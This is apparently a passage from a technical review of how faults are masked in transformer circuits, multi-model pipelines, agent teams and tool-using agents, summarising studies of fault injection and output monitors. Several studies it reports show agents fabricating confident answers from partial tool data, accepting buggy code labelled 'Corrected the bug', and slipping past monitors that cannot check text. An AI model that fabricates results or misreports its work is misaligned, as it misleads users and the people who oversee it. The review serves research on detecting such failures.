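For example, suppose a core adds 3λ logits and a counterweight adds −1λ, for a total of 2 in the intact model, where λ = 1. If damage halves the core's signal, the core loses 1.5 logits and the counterweight restores 0.5. If the signal disappears, the core loses 3 and the counterweight restores 1. In both cases, the counterweight hides one third of the core's loss. A backup that activates only above a threshold of damage would hide none of a small loss and perhaps most of a large one.

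Gong and colleagues show that certain heads become important after the main heads are removed, but they compare only two states, with and without the main heads, so their results can't show whether the change is abrupt or follows a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues ran their dose test on the same name-copying task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights, though the other three did not fit. Some of the best-known examples of backup may therefore be counterweights that push back less once the main heads are gone.

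Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured released opposition separately from other kinds of repair. Some heads, called copy-suppression heads, lower the logit of a name that the model is about to repeat. The researchers ablated the ten most important name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and divided up the repair:

| Source of repair | Logits |
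|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads that suppress less | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and MLPs | 0.51 |
| Normalisation (the remainder) | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.97 |

The copy-suppression heads had been subtracting only 0.41 logits, so they had little suppression left to release. When the researchers ablated 20 or more heads, the other heads and MLPs repaired at least twice as much as the released suppression did. This seems to support both mechanisms, though the 0.51 figure covers every part that the researchers had not classified as copy-suppressing, and some of these could be counterweights too. Finding out how many would require a test at several doses.

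Ahmad and colleagues present released opposition as *the* mechanism of self-repair. Their evidence supports it well for the directions they chose in the true-or-false task and for seven heads in GPT-2 small. They chose directions with an obvious link to truth or falsehood, so other directions may respond differently, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is not evidence about models in general. They also read each verdict at a single word, and they acknowledge that it is an open question whether the formula holds when a model writes longer text.

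### Larger models may hide less

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. They looked at ablations that removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each model. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up for all of the loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its normal margin. The largest, with 12 billion, made up for only about a quarter of it and ended about 0.38 logits below its normal margin.

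One reason is that the small model has more suppression to release, since its copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. The other attention heads also helped less as the models grew. In a test with somewhat greater damage, they offset about 80% of the damage that remained after this release in the smallest model and about 9% in the largest.

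In the LLaVA results, by contrast, the largest decoder was best at replacing missing context. The two kinds of compensation may depend on different things. LLaVA's decoder can infer the context from neighbouring patches, which a stronger language model probably does better. The small Pythia model recovers largely because it had been strongly suppressing the right answer.

The Pythia result matters in practice because developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. When Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues rounded the weights of ten name-copying heads in the smallest Pythia model to 4-bit numbers, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. They deliberately used a poor rounding method to make the damage visible, so a good one should do less harm. Still, a developer who tested a compression method on a small model and saw little change could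 easily miss damage that would show in a larger model's output.

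## Multi-model pipelines measured one component at a time

Separate models in a pipeline often pass on words, which people can read and correct, unlike the long lists of numbers passed between the layers of a network. Researchers can therefore use oracle replacement, which means replacing a component's output with a correct one and measuring how much the final result changes. In 2011, Parikh and Zitnick had people stand in for parts of a person detector in this way. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to find out which part of an image captioning system was most worth improving.

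### Correcting an image captioning system

The system had three components. A visual detector listed words for what it recognised in a picture and scored each one. A language model wrote the 500 most likely captions from those words, without access to the picture. A reranker then compared the captions with the picture and chose one. Crowdworkers judged the chosen caption satisfactory for 57.8% of 1,000 pictures.

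Other workers then corrected each component's output. For the detector, they added missing words and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they struck out captions that made no sense or were not fluent, also without seeing the picture. For the reranker, they picked the best of its top ten captions. The researchers fed these corrections back into the system and had workers judge the new captions.

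| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The paper's headline gains of 18%, 3% and 27% are relative. Correcting the reranker increased the number of satisfactory captions by 27%, or 15.8 per hundred pictures. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Even a perfect reranker could not have fixed every caption, because for 19.2% of the pictures most workers found no good caption among the ten candidates.

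The result of an oracle replacement depends on which corrections the oracle is allowed to make. Workers in this test could delete the language model's captions but not write new ones, so the 3% does not show that the model was nearly faultless. For one picture of an unusual scene with a horse, the detector correctly listed "horse", but none of the language model's captions described the scene, so deleting captions could not fix the error.

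The method is also expensive. Correcting all three components for these 1,000 pictures cost $1,850, about half of it for the language model.

### When a better word list gives a worse caption

Correcting only the objects in the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%. Correcting only the activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but a correction can still make an individual caption worse. Given the right activities, the language model sometimes combined them into nonsense such as "A woman holding an office".

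In another case, the detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the word, the caption got worse. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it produced a caption about a person instead. Wu and colleagues' street-scene detectors also got worse after an upstream improvement, even after being retrained. Nushi and colleagues left the later components unchanged.

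Some mistakes cannot be traced to a single component. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector gave "blender" a score of 0.57, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call such components entangled.

Because the components are entangled, the gains from correcting each one separately need not add up to the gain from correcting them all together. Separate tests count a caption twice if either of two corrections would fix it, and miss it if it needs both. Here the three separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain was 29.1, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. A team that tested only one component at a time could not have known that the sum was close to the joint gain.

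### How a change travels through a pipeline

Oracle replacement requires someone to supply the right answers. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) avoids this by measuring how strongly one component's output changes when another's does, which requires only records of what each component produced.

They compare pairs of runs and give each component a distance *d* between its two outputs. For a category such as "question" or "complaint", *d* is 0 if the two runs agree and 1 if they differ. For a set of documents, it is the share of all the documents that only one run retrieved. For text, it measures the difference in meaning. The sensitivity of a link between two components is then

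σ = average of (downstream change ÷ upstream change)

The average leaves out pairs in which the upstream output hardly changed. If a reworded search query differs by 0.2 and the retrieved documents differ by 0.3, the ratio for that pair is 1.5. A link with σ above 1 is an *amplifier*, one with σ below 1 is an *absorber*, and one with σ near 0 is insensitive.

A second measure, *occurrence-lift*, concerns how often changes spread and ignores their size:

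λ = P(downstream changes, if upstream changed) − P(downstream changes, if upstream did not)

If the downstream output changes in 90% of pairs when the upstream output has changed and in 30% when it has not, λ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Subtracting the 30% matters because language models often give different outputs for identical inputs.

Nilayam and Nayak multiply the sensitivities of the links to estimate the effect along a whole path. If three links have sensitivities of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.4, the path has a sensitivity of 0.24. A change of 0.5 at the start would become a change of about 0.12 at the end, even though the middle link amplifies it. The calculation assumes that each link's sensitivity, σ, is the same for small and large changes.

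### Two assistants in commercial use

Nilayam and Nayak of ServiceNow, a business software company, measured two conversational assistants that companies use. In one of them, System P, a rewriter rephrases the user's message, a signal analysis classifies it, and a discovery step retrieves information. A planner then decides what to do, and a composer writes the reply. They ran each of 500 messages through System P three times.

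| Link in System P | σ (mean ratio) | Median ratio | Occurrence-lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter → discovery | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Planner → composer | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Signal analysis → planner | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Discovery → composer | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Rewriter → planner | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Discovery → planner | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

On average, two links amplify changes and four absorb them, but even the two amplifiers absorbed the change in most pairs. Their ratio was below 1 in 52% to 65% of pairs and above 1.5 in 12% to 23%, with a maximum of about 7. The large ratios raise the average. For example, ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3 would average 1.1, even though three of the four pairs absorbed the change. In the rewriter's case, the large ratios came from single-word differences in a query that led to different documents.

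The path products were close to the measured values in the two cases the researchers checked. Multiplying the links from signal analysis to the composer gives 0.92, and the measured value was 0.88. The rewriter can affect the composer by three routes, whose products are 0.36, 0.35 and 0.32. The measured value was 0.37, so the largest product alone was a good estimate, though it's not obvious why the other two routes added so little.

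System Q has much larger sensitivities. Two language models, one fast and one slow, plan a search, a reranker orders the results, and a generator writes the reply. σ was 9.0 between the fast model and the reranker, but only 0.34 between the reranker and the generator. A change in the fast model's output grew about threefold by the time it reached the reply, which matches the product of the two sensitivities (9.0 × 0.34 ≈ 3.1).

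The ninefold figure probably overstates the fast model's influence. The reranker's output differed by an average of 0.54 between runs on the same input, more than any other component's. Dividing variation that large by a small upstream change gives a large ratio, such as 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25, even if the upstream change had no effect.

A public question-answering pipeline that Nilayam and Nayak also measured shows the problem more directly. The link from its first search query to its second had a σ of 3.2. But in pairs where the first query was identical, the second still differed by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.31 over all pairs, so most of the variation in the second query did not come from changes in the first. Nilayam and Nayak acknowledge that estimates from ordinary runs can be biased when components share a common cause.

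Deliberate changes are better evidence. Swapping the rewriter's prompt in System P changed the steps taken in 37.5% of runs, compared with 12.9% when a run was merely repeated. Flipping the signal analysis's classification changed the steps almost as often (36.5%), but it shifted the planner's output by about 0.27, while the new rewriter prompt shifted it by only about 0.01. That small change was still enough to flip a category that determines the next step.

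### Absorbed faults and absorbed improvements

When the link between a retriever and a writer is absorbing (σ is small), the writer may be repairing retrieval errors, or it may be ignoring the documents. Suppose a writer answers 70% of questions correctly from memory, whatever the retriever returns. Its σ is 0, and it gives right answers after many bad retrievals, but it would still answer only 70% correctly with a perfect retriever. Sensitivity alone cannot always distinguish this writer from one that uses good documents and detects bad ones, because it measures change rather than correctness.

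When a later component repairs an earlier one's errors, improving the earlier one also makes less difference to the final output. The invoice checker, for example, hid most of the difference between a good extractor and a poor one.

System Q's reranker seems to have been largely unnecessary. It was the noisiest component, and the generator absorbed most of its variation. After the team removed it, the replies became better and more consistent, and each query needed one fewer model call. Nilayam and Nayak give no figures for the improvement in quality. They point out that testing the reranker by itself would have shown it doing its assigned job.

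In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the link-by-link approach to teams of language-model agents, but also take correctness into account. They have another model score how severe the errors are, so that they can distinguish a correction from a new mistake. They emphasise that teams can adopt and correct errors in quite different ways and still reach the same final answer.

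One method estimates separately how much of an upstream error gets into an agent's input and how much of that the agent passes on. With a single type of error, if an agent's input picks up 80% of an upstream error and its output keeps half of that, the agent would pass on 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the error. Two such agents in a row would pass on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The full method tracks several types of error at once, such as factual mistakes and irrelevant content, because one type can lead to another.

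Yu and colleagues tested six ways of organising a team of agents, using three Qwen models. Their predictions of where injected errors would spread most had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, against 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly. They also used the method to choose which agent should receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over using no retrieval, and used 16% more tokens. Because the baseline had no retrieval at all, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent.

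### Faulty members in agent teams

The best-known early experiments on faulty agents date from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent in a team faulty and measured how much the team's results suffered. One method, AutoTransform, rewrites an agent's instructions so that it still does its job but makes subtle mistakes. The other, AutoInject, intercepts the agent's messages and replaces some lines or sentences, 20% by default, with wrong ones.

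| Team structure | Who communicates with whom | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others, who discuss among themselves | 5.5% |
| Flat | Everyone discusses with everyone | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The sizes of these losses are less certain than their order, since the paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods. The study also used only two existing systems for each structure, and these differed in more than structure. In the hierarchical teams, several agents worked on the same problem, and the faulty one was a debater or solver that other agents could contradict. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to an overseer that receives several versions of the answer. The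 advantage may therefore come from redundancy, as in a computer with three copies and a voter, rather than from having an overseer.

The average loss was largest in programming (22.6%), followed by mathematics (9.9%), judging texts (5.4%) and translation (4.7%). The small losses on translation are weak evidence that other agents corrected anything, because a poorly chosen word barely lowers a translation score, whereas a single wrong line can break a program. According to Huang, Zhou and colleagues, agents often overlook errors in such tasks because the tasks have no strict standard of correctness.

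Subtle errors got past the other agents more easily than obvious ones. When the researchers raised the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six systems did better, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. In one example of a subtle error, agents in all six systems accepted code with an unchanged bug because of the comment "Corrected the bug" next to it.

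Injected errors sometimes improved the final result. In one run, a program for Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake when AutoInject added another. A second agent spotted the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. Fault injection can thus trigger checks that the original fault would not have, which makes a team of agents look better at recovering than it is.

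The researchers then protected one of the linear teams by telling every agent to challenge the others' work and adding an inspector to check all messages. A faulty coder had lowered the team's programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. With both protections, the score rose to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The coder was still just as faulty, but this was now hard to detect from the score.

### Do agent teams amplify errors seventeenfold?

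Nilayam and Nayak cite a much larger effect, a 17.2-fold amplification of errors in unstructured agent teams. The figure comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. It applies to "independent" teams, whose members work separately before a final step joins their answers without comparing them.

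The 17.2 is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in records of the runs. It is not a ratio of wrong answers. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so the failure rate could not even have doubled. The figure also cannot describe a mistake passing from one agent to another, because independent agents exchange no messages.

| System | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
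|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised team (members debate) | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised team (one coordinator) | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid of the last two | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues give a slightly higher range, about 1.1 to 1.3. Either way, independent teams failed somewhat more often than single agents, and the other teams did about as well overall. A team with a trace-level amplification of 7.8 solved the most tasks.

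The trace-level figure by itself did not significantly predict success once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination. This test is weak because they gave each type of team one fixed value for all benchmarks, which makes the figure's effect hard to separate from that of the type's other features. They also report that teams in which members or a coordinator checked the work had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams had 4.6% more.

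None of this contradicts the 5.5% loss in hierarchical teams. Huang, Zhou and colleagues measured how much worse a team performed after they added a fault to it. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents, without adding faults to either.

A later study, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), shows another way to overestimate how errors spread. In its experiments, three agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent was told to name the wrong destination. When all agents received each other's messages, the rate of apparent false statements rose from 0.289 to 0.554. It looked as if the error had spread to the other agents, and an earlier version of the paper had concluded this from similar experiments.

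But the judge model had counted every mention of a wrong fact as a hallucination, even if the planner was only noting that the booking record named Lisbon although the task said Barcelona. Rodrigues had three other models label whether each output asserted the wrong fact or attributed it to another source. Of the 50 outputs in which the other two agents could have repeated the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and one gave the right destination. When only assertions counted, the effect of sharing messages was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

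Rodrigues withdrew the earlier claim. The apparent amplification was mostly agents catching their teammate's mistake, though a few results differed. Llama agents, for example, adopted the wrong destination in 2 of 40 outputs. The correction rests on ten trials with shared messages, and people have not yet checked the labels.

### A second route around the fault

More communication between agents can help a team or harm it. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams withstood random agent failures better when they had more members and more links between them. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and found that it spread step by step through chains of agents. When several upstream agents repeated the error, their messages reinforced each other unless the team corrected the error early. The two results are compatible because a link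 can carry either independent information or a copy of the same mistake.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with faulty messages instead of faulty agents. They dropped, delayed, replaced, shortened or altered messages in teams working on 100 tasks, such as managing an online shop or repairing software. Under these faults, flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, sequential teams in 3.3% and hierarchical teams in 3.2%. In the 2024 experiments, hierarchical teams had come first and flat teams second.

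The reversal has more to do with how the agents were connected than with what the teams were called. In this study, the hierarchical team had one supervisor and one worker, so there was no second version of the answer. The flat team was a chain with an extra link that carried the worker's original evidence straight to the agent making the final decision. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the regular link that ran parallel to the extra one. When Zhou and colleagues dropped messages earlier, before the two routes split, the flat team's advantage was less than 0.7 points.

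The failure rates also depend on a strict definition of success. For some tasks, a right answer counted as a success only if the expected evidence had reached the deciding agent. In one failed run, the answer was correct and would have passed an ordinary test of final answers, but three pieces of evidence were missing from the message that supported it.

Changing the language model made little difference. In a matched set of faulty runs, switching to another model fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat structure fixed 19.3% to 27.0%.

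A smaller experiment with the same teams produced a clear case of masking. The flat team succeeded in every faulty run, so its recovery rate was 100%. Yet in 97.2% of those runs, an agent had accepted wrong evidence. When the researchers added a check that rejects such evidence and fetches it again, the wrong acceptances disappeared but the success rate stayed at 100%, so the final scores alone would not have shown the check's effect.

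They then let the fault reach more of the team's messages. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18. The protected teams could check evidence, fetch it again, and resend lost requests.

| Where the fault struck | Sequential | Sequential, protected | Flat | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First delivery and later attempts | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
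| Every route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flat team's score stayed perfect when the fault also affected later attempts, but fell to zero when the fault reached the extra link. Protection could not help then, because fetching the evidence again delivered another corrupted copy.

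## Agents that finish tasks after a tool returns wrong data

An agent that works alone can also receive false information, because it learns about the outside world mainly through its tools. It runs in a loop. The language model issues a *call*, such as a request for a product's price. The tool returns a *result*, and the model uses it to choose the next action. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on calls.

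Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to order the cheaper of two kettles. If the price service times out, the agent gets an error message instead of a price. But if the service returns a price of −€35 for one kettle, that is a *silent fault*, because the wrong price is in the expected format and comes with no error message. The agent may accept the price and order that kettle because −35 is the smaller number.

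The agent may also order the right kettle anyway. It can repeat the call, which works if the fault was temporary, or look up the price with another tool. It can use prior knowledge to infer that −€35 should be €35, since prices are never negative and €35 is normal for a kettle. Or it may not need the correct price, because the kettle listed at −€35 is still the cheaper one.

In the last case the corruption was harmless, while in the others the agent recovered. The agent could also order the right kettle but enter −€35 in an expense report that nobody checks. A score that counts correct orders treats all three outcomes as equal successes.

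*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to silent faults by giving language models a broken calculator, whose wrong answers they often copied. Researchers now study the problem mostly through fault injection, in which they corrupt a tool's result and record what the agent does next.

### Faults copied from real incidents

Injected faults can be unrealistic, so it helps to base them on faults that have occurred. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the system kept its data. The language model that read this data wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. All the automatic tests passed, and people were the first to notice about 70% of such failures.

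In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) turned Wu's incidents into eight types of fault and injected these into 80 multi-step workflows from ToolMaze, a benchmark introduced in *When Tools Fail* (2026). The faults changed only the text the agent saw, not the underlying data.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 52 of 80 (65.0%) |
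| Trackable runs in which the corrupted value spread | 12 of 61 | 15 of 61 |
| Runs in the row above that still passed | 7 | 10 |

In a separate test on other ToolMaze workflows, the same two models completed 74 of 114 fault-free runs (65%). The comparison is rough because the workflows differ, but the completion rate with faulty tools doesn't show that anything was wrong with them.

A corrupted value counted as spreading if a distinctive piece of it, at least eight characters long, appeared in a later tool call or the final answer. This happened in about one in five trackable runs, and about two thirds of those runs passed. The true share is probably higher, because the method cannot track short values such as a wrong price. In the other completed runs, the agent may have recovered or never used the bad value, and the completion score is the same in both cases.

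ToolMaze's own silent faults did far more damage than the incident faults. They affected the same tools in the same 80 workflows, but Flash completed only 14 runs and Pro only 13. One likely reason is that half of ToolMaze's faults persisted when the agent tried again, whereas the incident faults affected the first suitable result, so a second call could return correct data. An agent's recovery rate therefore depends as much on the fault as on the agent.

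Whether an agent finishes a task also depends on which value is wrong. In another experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah gave Flash 50 customer service tasks for an online shop. Flash completed 6 when the tool returned an impossible order status and 35 when the tool returned a payment that did not match the price of the items. An agent presumably needs the status to decide what it may do with an order, but can often ignore the payment total.

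### How a monitor learns what normal results look like

Panthi and Abdelfattah built a program, the outcome monitor, that checks each result before the agent uses it. It relies on *contracts*, which are rules about a tool's results. To mine them for ToolMaze, another program examines calls and results from fault-free runs of other workflows. It keeps a rule only if the rule held in every sample and there were enough samples. The examples in this table are invented:

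| Rule | Samples needed | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A field repeats a value from the call | At least 2 | The agent asks about flight 212 and gets flight 221 |
| A number is always positive | At least 3 | A price of −35 |
| A category takes one of a few values | At least 4, with no more than 8 different values | An order status of "purple" |
| One number is a linear function of another | At least 4, with 3 different values | 20 °C appears beside 86 °F |
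| One date never precedes another | At least 2 | A return flight leaves before the outbound one |

The program would find that the Fahrenheit temperature always equals 1.8 × the Celsius temperature + 32. At 20 °C that gives 68 °F, so 86 °F breaks the rule. The program also identifies which fields normally appear and what type of data they contain. It derived 15,041 rules from 400 workflows in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

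The rules work much better on structured values than on text. In the incident experiment with Flash, the monitor flagged 25 of 30 faults (83%) that changed structured values, but only 6 of 27 (22%) that corrupted plausible text. A program can check whether a price is positive, but none of these rules can check whether a paragraph is true. An error page in a text field is still text, and the monitor caught only 3 of 10. It caught none of the eight truncated results. Even a structured value can be wrong without breaking a rule, for example if a price of €35 becomes €53 and no other field depends on it.

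When a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds a warning that describes the problem and lists tools that could supply the data. The agent can ignore the warning. On ToolMaze's own silent faults, these warnings raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

The list of tools seems to have made the difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers attached a general caution to every result, saying that it might be wrong. Agents completed 29 of 114 runs without the caution, 30 with it, and 43 when the caution also listed alternative tools.

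The warnings did not change the number of completed runs with the incident faults. Most runs already succeeded, so the completion score had little room to improve even where the monitor had found a fault.

### When two fault-free runs disagree

A fault can also go unseen because agents are inconsistent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems, such as a file system and a travel booking service. Each faulty run contained one fault. Kraishan counted the agent as recovered if it left the system in exactly the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task.

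Language models vary from run to run, so two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. That rate is the right baseline for the faulty runs.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
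| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate. The effects of the other three faults were within ordinary variation. Someone who compared each faulty run with a single fault-free run might conclude that silent wrong values ruined about 40% of runs, but about 37% would have differed even without the fault.

The same variation can hide a real effect. If all the runs were independent, the 2.9-point gap between 63.3% and 60.4% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a test would need roughly 4,400 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Kraishan had fewer than 400 of each. Unlike masking, this can happen without anything compensating for the fault, because the final score is too noisy to show the fault's effect.

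The end state also does not include what the agent tells the user. Kraishan's silent faults changed only the value the agent read, so an agent that reported a wrong account balance could leave the system in the correct state and count as recovered. In 41% of the runs with a silent fault, the agent did not treat the result as a problem.

For any given type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed a problem. Once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, and the remaining advantage could have been due to chance. Across all faults, agents recovered about equally often whether they noticed a problem (55.6% of runs) or not (55.7%), because they nearly always notice a missing tool but often cannot work around it.

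Asking two of the models to check every result did not help them notice more faults.

### Answers built on half the data

A tool result that has been cut short is especially likely to mislead an agent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server, injecting nine types of fault and comparing the agents' answers with known correct ones. Across 2,100 runs, the agents were right in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%, which the paper calls fabrication.

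In one run, the agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent may have added those rows correctly, but it reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows" when the correct total was $48,750. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs where the tool returned partial data, the highest rate among the nine fault types. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

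To find out whether the content of the result caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues corrupted the same calls in three ways:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents gave more correct answers when the tool refused the request and returned nothing than when it returned part of the data. Every task had another route to the answer, and a refusal gave the agent a reason to look for it. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call no more than once. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, because the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them.

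The rate of correct answers after partial data (39.5% in the main experiment) is a poor measure of recovery. Of the 324 runs in this condition, 17 never reached the fault, and the fault changed nothing in another 84, for instance because the result had only one row. That left 223 runs with damaged data. The agents answered correctly in 128 runs, but up to 101 of those could have had undamaged data, so the recovery rate among the 223 could be anywhere from 12% to 57%.

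Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that checks whether the numbers in an answer appear in the tools' results or follow from them. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when tools returned partial data. If a tool returns half the rows and the agent adds them up correctly, the total follows from the tool's results, so this kind of check can't catch the error. Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor had the same weakness, though it used different rules.

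Written reasoning seems to offer some protection. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning before they acted, fabrication rose to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Kraishan, however, found that models designed to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families, although they changed their next action more often. Both findings can be true, because Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning from the same agents, whereas Kraishan compared models that also differ in training.

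Real tools can return partial data even when no one has injected a fault. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures in 15 scientific tools, such as databases of genes and clinical trials. Most arose in the interface through which programs query a database (52 cases) or in the software that connects this interface to the agent (25). Missing data was the most common problem. The researchers chose tools whose documentation showed signs of trouble, so these numbers do not measure how common such failures are in general.

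### Giving ten models the same wrong value

Agents that work freely are hard to compare because they meet a fault at different moments and with different information. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) solved this by recording e-commerce workflows, replaying each one up to a chosen point and letting the agent continue from there. They prepared three versions of each of 167 points, with a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure.

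The ten models succeeded in 72% to 83% of cases when the tool returned the correct value, 51% to 56% when it failed explicitly, and 28% to 40% when it returned a wrong value without signaling an error. All of them could have recovered by repeating the recorded call, which returned the correct value the next time.

On average, agents noticed that a tool had silently returned wrong data and tried to do something about it in 24% of runs. These runs succeeded 65.5% of the time when the agent called the original tool again and 38.7% of the time when it did not. Calling the tool again did not always lead to success, partly because some agents obtained usable data and then replaced it with a guess or added claims that the data did not support.

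At least half of the successes after a silent error came from runs in which the agent showed no sign of noticing the error. The average success rate after a silent error was about 33%. Even if every agent had succeeded in 65.5% of the runs where it noticed the error, those runs would account for only 16 of the 33 percentage points.

Some of these errors were harmless. In one case, the tool reported that people watched a video for 77 seconds instead of 64, but the task only asked whether the time exceeded 60 seconds. A language model compared the answers that the true and false values would give, and classified only 21 of the 167 errors as harmless. Excluding those 21 lowered the share of normal performance that agents kept only slightly, from 41.6% to 40.8%. Agents may have kept this much because they used other information in the recorded workflow without mentioning it, or because the model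 that graded the answers was too lenient.

The type of error mattered more than the choice of model. Agents kept only 18% of their normal success rate when a category was too broad or too narrow, but 61% when the tool had confused two similar items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks wrong only in context. For example, "blockchain" is a plausible interest unless the user mostly watches local football.

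An agent also cannot correct a fault until it has seen evidence of it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines when this evidence arrives. In one of its examples, a tool wrongly reports that it has changed a flight reservation. An agent can discover the error by rereading the reservation, but if it replies to the customer first, it will already have misinformed them.

Among 1,191 faulty runs, He and colleagues found 44 in which the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. Counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would exaggerate how often the agents had a fair chance to recover.

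### Recovery in older and newer models

A single model's success can also vary widely with the type of explicit error. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) asked agents to create an issue and write a report in GitLab, a system software teams use to manage their work. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini, an older model, was given one automatic retry. The model fully succeeded in 46 of 48 runs in which GitLab temporarily refused requests because it had received too many. It succeeded in none of the 24 runs in which the server rejected the first three attempts to write anything.

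Newer models did better in a later experiment with 84 recoverable runs per model. GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 67 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in all 84, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83. The outcome of GPT-6.1 Sol's remaining run is unknown.

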